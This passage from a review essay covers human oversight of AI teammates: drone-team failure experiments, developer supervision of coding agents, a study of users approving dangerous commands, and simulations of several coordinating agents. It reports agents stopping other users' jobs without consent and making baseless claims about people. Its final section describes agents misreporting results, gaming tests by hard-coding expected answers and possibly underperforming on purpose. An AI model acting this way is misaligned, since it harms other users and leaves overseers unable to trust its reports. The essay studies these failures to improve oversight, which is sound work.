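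Lematta looked instead at whether teams tried anything new, and counted messages in 19 teams that were outside the usual routine and had new wording or went between a new combination of people. The best teams sent an average of 46 such messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest 36. Only the difference between the best and middle groups was reliable, and only by a lenient standard (*p* < .10). Out of about two failures per mission, the best teams overcame 1.80, the middle group 1.43 and the weakest 1.15. So the weakest teams experimented more than the middle group but recovered less often. Trying something new helps if it suits the problem, but a navigator who starts sending the photographer unnecessary details during a failure makes things worse.

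### Training people to share information or to expect mistakes

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short training session could help teams recover from failures. They started with the three most and three least effective teams in the ten-mission experiment. In those teams, equipment failures seemed to require people to share information promptly, while agent failures required them to keep trying with the pilot. The researchers designed a different kind of training for each type of failure.

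Sixty people in 30 teams took part, ten teams for each kind of training and ten in a control group. An experimenter again played the pilot. Every team watched a half-hour slideshow and flew a 40-minute practice mission, which differed between the groups:

- In coordination coaching, the slides explained what information each member had and encouraged people to share it. During practice, the pilot waited only 20 seconds before it sent or requested information about a target, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups.
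- In trust-calibration training, the slides warned that the pilot was "still in development" and made mistakes. During practice, it was slow to respond, and a researcher told participants to send their messages again.
- The control group learned the basic task and practised with the pilot's ordinary script.

The teams then flew one normal mission and four with two failures each. New failures included a cut in communication from the photographer to the pilot, which the team could overcome by passing messages through the navigator, and a gradual shutdown of everyone's screens. Johnson and colleagues report these differences from the control group:

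| | Coordination coaching | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agent failures overcome | More (*p* = .024) | No clear difference |
| Information pushed per request | More (*p* = .030) | No clear difference |
| Efficiency at targets | Higher (*p* = .007) | No clear difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher (*p* = .002) |
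| Longer questionnaire about trust | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination coaching helped with agent failures but not with equipment failures, even though the researchers had designed it for the latter. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the equipment failures in this experiment required more complicated coordination. A photographer who can't reach the pilot has to find a new route for messages, and the coaching had only made people faster at the usual routine. When the pilot is confused, sending the usual information promptly and repeatedly may be enough. Agent failures are often harder to notice, but once somebody notices one, fixing it can be simpler than working around a broken communication link.

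The result also strengthens the case for entrainment, the idea that one member's habits spread to the rest of the team. In the earlier experiment with different pilots, the program's silence could explain why its teams shared less. Here the pilot returned to its ordinary script after practice, so the coached teams' higher ratio of pushing to pulling must have come from changes in the people. But the slides had also told people to share information, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the pilot's example.

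The evidence for better recovery is thin. Each group had ten teams, and each team faced three agent failures, including the cyber-attack, so the comparison rests on 30 failures per group. The analysis of efficiency also seems to treat every target as a separate case, although targets photographed by the same team are not independent. The coaching is worth testing again because it required only one practice mission and a change to the pilot's timing.

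Trust-calibration training mainly changed what people said about the pilot. Their stated trust was about the same after four missions of failures, and higher than in either of the other groups. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as calibration, because the training's warning had prepared people for mistakes. But the groups' trust did not differ significantly after the first mission, so there is no clear sign that the warning made people more cautious initially. Calibrated trust should also fall if an agent turns out to be less reliable than people thought. The training may have taught people to excuse the pilot's failures.

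A fairer explanation for why this training didn't improve recovery is that participants had little chance to benefit from better judgment about when to rely on the pilot. Calibrated trust is most useful when people have alternatives, such as doing a task themselves or switching the agent off. These participants could only keep working with the pilot or give up on the target.

Neither group practised handling a variety of unexpected problems. Earlier research on all-human teams found that "perturbation training", which disrupts a team's routine during practice, prepares people for new conditions. Johnson and colleagues recommend exploring it for teams with an AI member too. It seems a natural way to prepare for equipment failures, because it makes people look for other ways to get a message through.

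### Measuring how fast a team recovers

Grimm and colleagues measured how the whole system changed during failures, because counting the failures a team overcame doesn't show whether it recovered quickly or only just in time. They used data from both the ten-mission and the training experiments.

Every second, they recorded the state of about 40 signals, covering the messages, each member's controls and the drone itself. They then calculated how varied these states were over the previous two minutes, using a measure called entropy:

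*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the time spent in state *i*. *H* is 0 if nothing changes for two minutes, and 2 if the system divides the time equally among four states. Grimm and colleagues call a rise in entropy "reorganization" because it means the team and its equipment are doing a wider variety of things than before.

Entropy rose during failures in both experiments. In the ten-mission experiment, it was higher during agent failures than during equipment failures (*p* = .003), and the same pattern appeared in the simpler missions of the training experiment but not in the more complex ones. This fits with agent failures demanding more from a team, but a faulty pilot also raises entropy by itself. If it keeps changing the altitude for the wrong target, the drone and its controls pass through new states even if both teammates do nothing. Entropy also rose by about the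 same amount in strong and weak teams, so how much a team reorganizes is a poor predictor of whether it will recover.

How quickly entropy changes may be more informative. Grimm and colleagues measured how long each team took to show its first extreme entropy value, reach its peak and settle down again. During agent failures in the ten-mission experiment, faster changes in the drone's own signals were associated with higher efficiency at the target (*r* of about −.33), accounting for roughly 11% of the differences in efficiency. The researchers tested 192 such correlations in that experiment, and only three, all from this one comparison, were stronger than .3. During equipment failures, some weaker correlations showed slower teams doing better.

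The method also defines "extreme" relative to the rest of the same failure, so it gives every team a reaction time, even if the team never reacted. These measures are interesting for research, but a manager couldn't yet use them to tell which teams are prepared for a failure.

The same paper offers a simpler score, which is a team's efficiency on the target after the failure minus its efficiency on the target where the failure happened. One team scored 938 during an agent failure and 974 on the next target, a gain of 36. Another fell to 622 and then reached 935, a gain of 313. The second team gets the much larger "resilience" score because the failure hurt it more. Grimm and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend looking at both targets separately. They sorted teams by their most common result:

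| On the failure target | On the next target | Number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 29 |
| Good | Poor | 0 |
| Poor | Good | 9 |
| Poor | Poor | 19 |

The numbers add up to 57, but only 52 teams took part in the two experiments, so the table may count some teams twice. Still, only nine teams typically recovered in the everyday sense of doing badly and then improving. Most either coped with failures as they happened or did poorly on both targets. Without a score from before each failure, we can't tell whether the failures set those weaker teams back or they would have struggled anyway.

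### Failures that came with a solution

In both experiments, the researchers had planned a solution to every failure. The pilot, for example, was scripted to understand eventually if people kept repeating the right altitude. A real program may never understand. The important skill is then knowing when to stop explaining and find another way to do the work, which neither experiment could measure.

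The failures were also simpler than real ones because a person was playing the pilot. An experimenter can misunderstand one message on cue and then behave normally, while a faulty program may do several odd things at once. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* examines four unplanned agent failures, which had no scripted solution.

The participants were mostly students with little more than an hour of training. Experienced operators would probably know more ways around a broken display, but they might be slower to suspect a pilot that had worked well for years. These participants had little chance to become complacent, since something failed twice in every mission after the first. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people correct an agent they already have reason to watch than of whether they would notice its first failure in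 six months. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, which covers similar research on ships, calls for longer studies in real workplaces.

The scoring also combines noticing a problem with correcting it. If a team has seven minutes, takes five to notice that the pilot has misunderstood, and needs three more to correct it, the team fails, just as it would if it had never noticed. But a team that notices too late to finish needs a quicker way to correct the pilot, such as a button that returns the drone to the last target, while a team that never notices needs a better way to see what the pilot is doing. Researchers could distinguish these failures by using the existing chat logs to record when someone first mentions the problem.

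## How people supervise LLM agents in shared work

People who supervise an LLM agent at work usually have other tasks, decide for themselves how closely to check it, and often never learn what they missed. In the later drone experiments, by contrast, participants had no other tasks, and almost every mission had two failures. Most of the evidence about how people supervise LLM agents comes from software development.

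### What developers do before, during and after a task

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All but one used agents for their jobs several times a week. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. The interviews are good evidence of the methods experienced people use, but they can't show how common each method is or how many errors it catches.

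Supervision began before the agent started work. Developers wrote standing instructions, decided which actions the agent could take without asking, and listed things it must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. This kind of control also seems to matter to people outside large companies. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, analysed early Reddit discussions about OpenClaw, software for hosting one's own agent. In those discussions, human control mostly meant permissions, limits on what the agent could do, and ways to undo its actions.

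Developers then planned the task with the agent. They asked it for a design, questioned its choices and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test. If the agent still misunderstood, some wrote the crucial code themselves. In the drone experiment where people wrongly believed the pilot was a program, they seemed to plan less with it. These developers had learned to plan more, because an agent without a plan makes the decisions itself, sometimes inconsistently. One described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it, and decided differently hours later.

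Hardly any developers watched the agent while it worked. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that close monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track even when given the right information, so the developer stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. The drone teams couldn't stop and start again when their pilot misunderstood them.

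Interviewees mentioned reviewing the finished work more often than any other form of supervision. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because developers hadn't written the code themselves and had to reread it after each correction in case the agent had changed something elsewhere. If a program takes 20 minutes to read and needs three corrections, reading it in full four times takes 80 minutes.

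It is therefore understandable that developers used shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Reading the agent's plan instead of its code | Places where the agent departed from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Requirements that no test covers |
| Skimming summaries, diagrams or lists of functions | Mistakes in the details |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Mistakes that only a specialist would recognize |

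One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests were good and captured everything the product's designers wanted. This is true, but guaranteeing it would be very hard because somebody would have to think of every requirement in advance. The silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the automatic check.

The last shortcut is the most worrying. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents can easily make the same one, especially if the request leaves something out.

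Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They may be right, since checking everything often takes more effort than it saves. But the interviews didn't measure errors, so we can't tell which shortcuts were worth the risk.

### How approval changes with experience

Usage records can show what people do without relying on their memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

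People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but now step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but people also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context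 or a correction in only about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt).

The heaviest users in the comparison are also unusual. Anthropic's comparison, published on 18 February 2026, covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that point, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who kept using it.

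The records also don't show how carefully people read the result afterwards. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time or need to interrupt. But the longest turns grew longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

Fewer interventions can also mean that an agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

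In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is roughly the reverse of what one would want if complex work contains more mistakes. But a language model classified each action on its own, so the figures exclude any later review of the finished work.

### Approving a dangerous command

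People's approvals aren't strong evidence of oversight either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they evidently read the plans, though many of the rejections may have been matters of taste.

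A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what the 97% means. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. An automatic check, which uses a second AI model to judge each action, evaluated the same commands. The published totals give these counts:

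| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. People rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with approval becoming a reflex, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest.

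The counts also suggest that a person would add little as a second reviewer here. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and people rejected six of those, or about 5%. Using both would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and the automatic check tended to miss the same commands, as two people who share a check do.

The 13.6% rejection rate is probably lower than it would be among people protecting their own work, because the testers used an environment set up for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer. Its account of the experiment omits how many safe commands the testers or the automatic check rejected. Still, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and only a large correction would make that result reassuring.

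Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and the system may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model now reviews actions instead of the user. This relieves people of a job they did badly, but the check only looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. People still have to find other mistakes, such as a program that calculates a customer's balance incorrectly.

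### One scientist and a team of agents

Working with several agents leaves a written record of who corrected whom. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) analysed such records from three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist directed a lead agent, which passed tasks to specialist agents. The specialists ran the X-ray instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live reports. The experiments involved more than 50 hours of active work on samples of tiny crystals.

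An AI model then went through the transcripts and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The lead agent introduced the most errors, 45% to 61% depending on the experiment, and caught many of them itself. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, but caught another participant's error in 18% of corrections in the first and third experiments and 8% in the second.

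The scientist checked whether the results made physical sense, while the agents were good at diagnosing faults through code and logs. In one case, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on the map of results that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. A specialist agent found and corrected the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

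The agents also corrected the scientist, catching a wrong data folder, a value that was off by a factor of ten and a mistaken belief that no data had arrived yet. An agent that questions its supervisor's instructions can therefore prevent some errors that checking the agent's work would not.

These figures don't measure how good the team's oversight was, because they cover only errors that somebody caught. If the team corrected 60 errors and missed 40, the record would contain only the 60. The labels are also uncertain. A human annotator who checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events confirmed between 62% and 86%. The results come from one scientist with one set of agents, so a less experienced or less attentive person might have noticed far fewer errors.

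### The supply of second reviewers

According to Luthra and colleagues, this kind of automated experiment usually needs three experts, one each for measurement, analysis and deciding what to measure next, but with the agents it needed only one. Using one expert makes the experiment much easier to schedule, but it also leaves two fewer people who might spot a mistake.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* gives experimental evidence that other employers could make the same choice. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing ideas for real business problems in their own units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know how each proposal was produced then rated its quality.

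Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A manager who looked only at these averages would see little reason to add a second person when one is already using AI.

Suppose a company has 200 employees in 100 pairs, and each pair writes one proposal, so two people know each proposal well. If the company gives everyone AI and has them work alone, it gets 200 proposals of similar or better quality, but only one person knows each well. For a second person to check each proposal, every employee would have to review a colleague's proposal as well as write their own. They would also be reviewing work they took no part in, much like the developers who had to review code they hadn't written.

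The experiment doesn't show that using fewer pairs would do harm. The experts rated ideas at an early stage, when there are few definite errors to find, so they had little chance to reward a pair for catching one. The researchers also didn't follow the company afterwards to see whether it did use fewer pairs. They found that AI helped mainly by producing better ideas, not by helping people choose among them, so human judgment kept some of its value.

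Teams that keep all their members may still run short of reviewers, because there is more to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite Sarkar's finding that organizations using the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, merged 26% more code changes than organizations without it. If total review time stays the same, an increase of that size cuts the average time per change by about a fifth.

Relying on AI for answers may also make it harder for junior staff to become experienced reviewers. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer at Anthropic who said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". The engineer acknowledged that AI can answer faster and more effectively. But a question also gives a senior colleague a chance to notice that the junior one is solving the wrong problem, and juniors who ask less may learn less about what experienced people look for. This is only one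 engineer's impression, and juniors could instead learn faster from an AI that is always available.

### When every colleague has an agent

People who work alone with an agent may still share a budget, a calendar or a codebase with their colleagues. Their agents then have to coordinate, and each person sees only part of what happens.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated this with 77 scenarios in four settings. In some runs, one agent acted for every user. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. No people took part. With Claude Opus 5, the averages in three of the settings were:

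| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code changes before a release | Value of included changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 70% |

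In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or made a group booking. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

In the group bookings, a request could be sent and still have no effect. Somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but that agent had received it before committing in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. When the agent hadn't received the request by then, it honoured it much less often. A user whose own agent reports passing on the request could easily think the matter is settled.

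Paliskara and colleagues had the software block orders until the agent had read its messages. When they reran previously failed bookings with Opus 5, 73% succeeded with the block, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged. They separately tested a rule against overriding others and ordering too early, which helped less.

LLM agents sometimes fail even when they have the information they need. Some clinic patients gave the details of their condition over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 agents failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told them not to do this and to act on what they heard from other callers, the separate agents did better than the single agent.

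Agents also acted against other users. In the computing-budget task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. The people whose jobs were stopped would find out only afterward, and a manager who looked only at the group's result would have no reason to object, because runs with this interference usually scored higher.

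In the group bookings, more than half of the runs with separate Claude agents contained a claim about a person that the agent had no basis for. A language model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't compare its judgments with human ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. Such claims would be hard for people to catch. If an agent says a colleague is happy to pay more, only that colleague knows better, and they may never see the message.

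The simulations show what agents do when nobody intervenes. Real users might ask each other about an order before paying for it, or notice that a job has stopped. But they would have to talk to each other to do this, and using an agent to arrange things is convenient because it saves them from having to talk.

### How the workplace differs from the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on AI teammates differ from this kind of work in at least seven ways:

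| | Typical experiment | LLM agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Short scripted messages, or none | Fluent prose and code |
| Amount of work | One label, message or short task at a time | Runs that can last 45 minutes or more |
| Errors | Frequent, and planted by the researchers | Usually unannounced, at an unknown rate |
| Acquaintance | An hour or a few | Weeks or months |
| Stakes | Points or small payments | Mostly minor and reversible, occasionally severe |
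| Agents | Usually one | Often several, including colleagues' agents |
| Who is answerable | Nobody, once the session ends | The person who submits the work, or their employer |

Better language skills remove some of the drone teams' problems, but fluency can also mislead people. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue from earlier research that people may treat fluency as reliable evidence that an agent's output is correct. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, and said that it sounded very confident when it did.

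People can examine a short message completely, but not everything an agent does in 45 minutes, so they have to choose what to look at. Most experiments make this choice for them by presenting one item at a time.

Errors are frequent in experiments because researchers need enough of them to count. In the coding experiment, four of every six programs were defective. Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command per session, which is closer to working with a good agent. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while the programmers caught 39% of the silent defects. Rarity may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and people also differed, so how much it explains is unclear.

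People also spend far more time with an agent at work than participants in the drone experiments spent with the pilot. Those participants flew ten 40-minute missions, which total less than seven hours, while Anthropic reported later in 2026 that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The extra time could help users learn where the agent errs, or simply make them more comfortable with it. The rise in automatic approval fits both explanations.

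In Anthropic's records, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a day would take eight irreversible ones, which a person could examine properly if the software identified them. Reversible actions can still do harm, because somebody has to discover a mistake before they can undo it.

Having more agents can add checks as well as errors. The scientist at Brookhaven supervised a team of agents that regularly corrected each other. In the simulations, larger teams often had fewer agents that did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16 agents. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may explain some of the drop, but a supervisor can't assume that more agents will mean more checking.

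Finally, Chen and colleagues point out that an AI lacks the reputation, expected role and accountability that help people interpret a human colleague's mistake. Responsibility for its work therefore falls on the people around it. This can make them more careful than participants in an experiment, as it did the developer who read every line before facing colleagues in a meeting. The effect is weaker when several people share an agent and haven't agreed who is responsible for which part.

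### Agents that cheat or overstate their results

Most AI teammates in the laboratory experiments made honest mistakes. The exception was the drone pilot that misreported its course in the simulated cyber-attack. Researchers have since found LLM agents misreporting their own results even when no one had attacked the system.

Luthra and colleagues cite two examples. Kim and others studied papers that advanced agents wrote on open research problems, and found that most of the papers reported results that didn't trace back to the agents' logs. Audits suggested that this was partly because the agents checked their own work leniently. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, agents that could score their own scientific models inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the expected answers into the program.

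Cheating undermines the developers' shortcuts in particular. Someone who treats passed tests as proof can still catch an agent that misunderstood the task, if the misunderstanding makes a test fail. But an agent that cheats may write code just to pass the tests, so passing them doesn't show that the code does what was asked. Reading the agent's summary won't help either if it overstates the result.

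An agent could also do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. This would be harder to detect because the work may contain no errors. For example, a report can be accurate throughout but cover only four of the ten relevant documents. To notice the problem, a supervisor needs to know what the agent could have done, perhaps from its earlier work or from giving the same task to another agent.

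To deal with inflated results, Zhong and colleagues used two additional agents. One scored each model on held-out data, and the other compared every claimed improvement with the record of how the original agent had achieved it. A developer can do something similar on a small scale by hiding a few tests from the coding agent.
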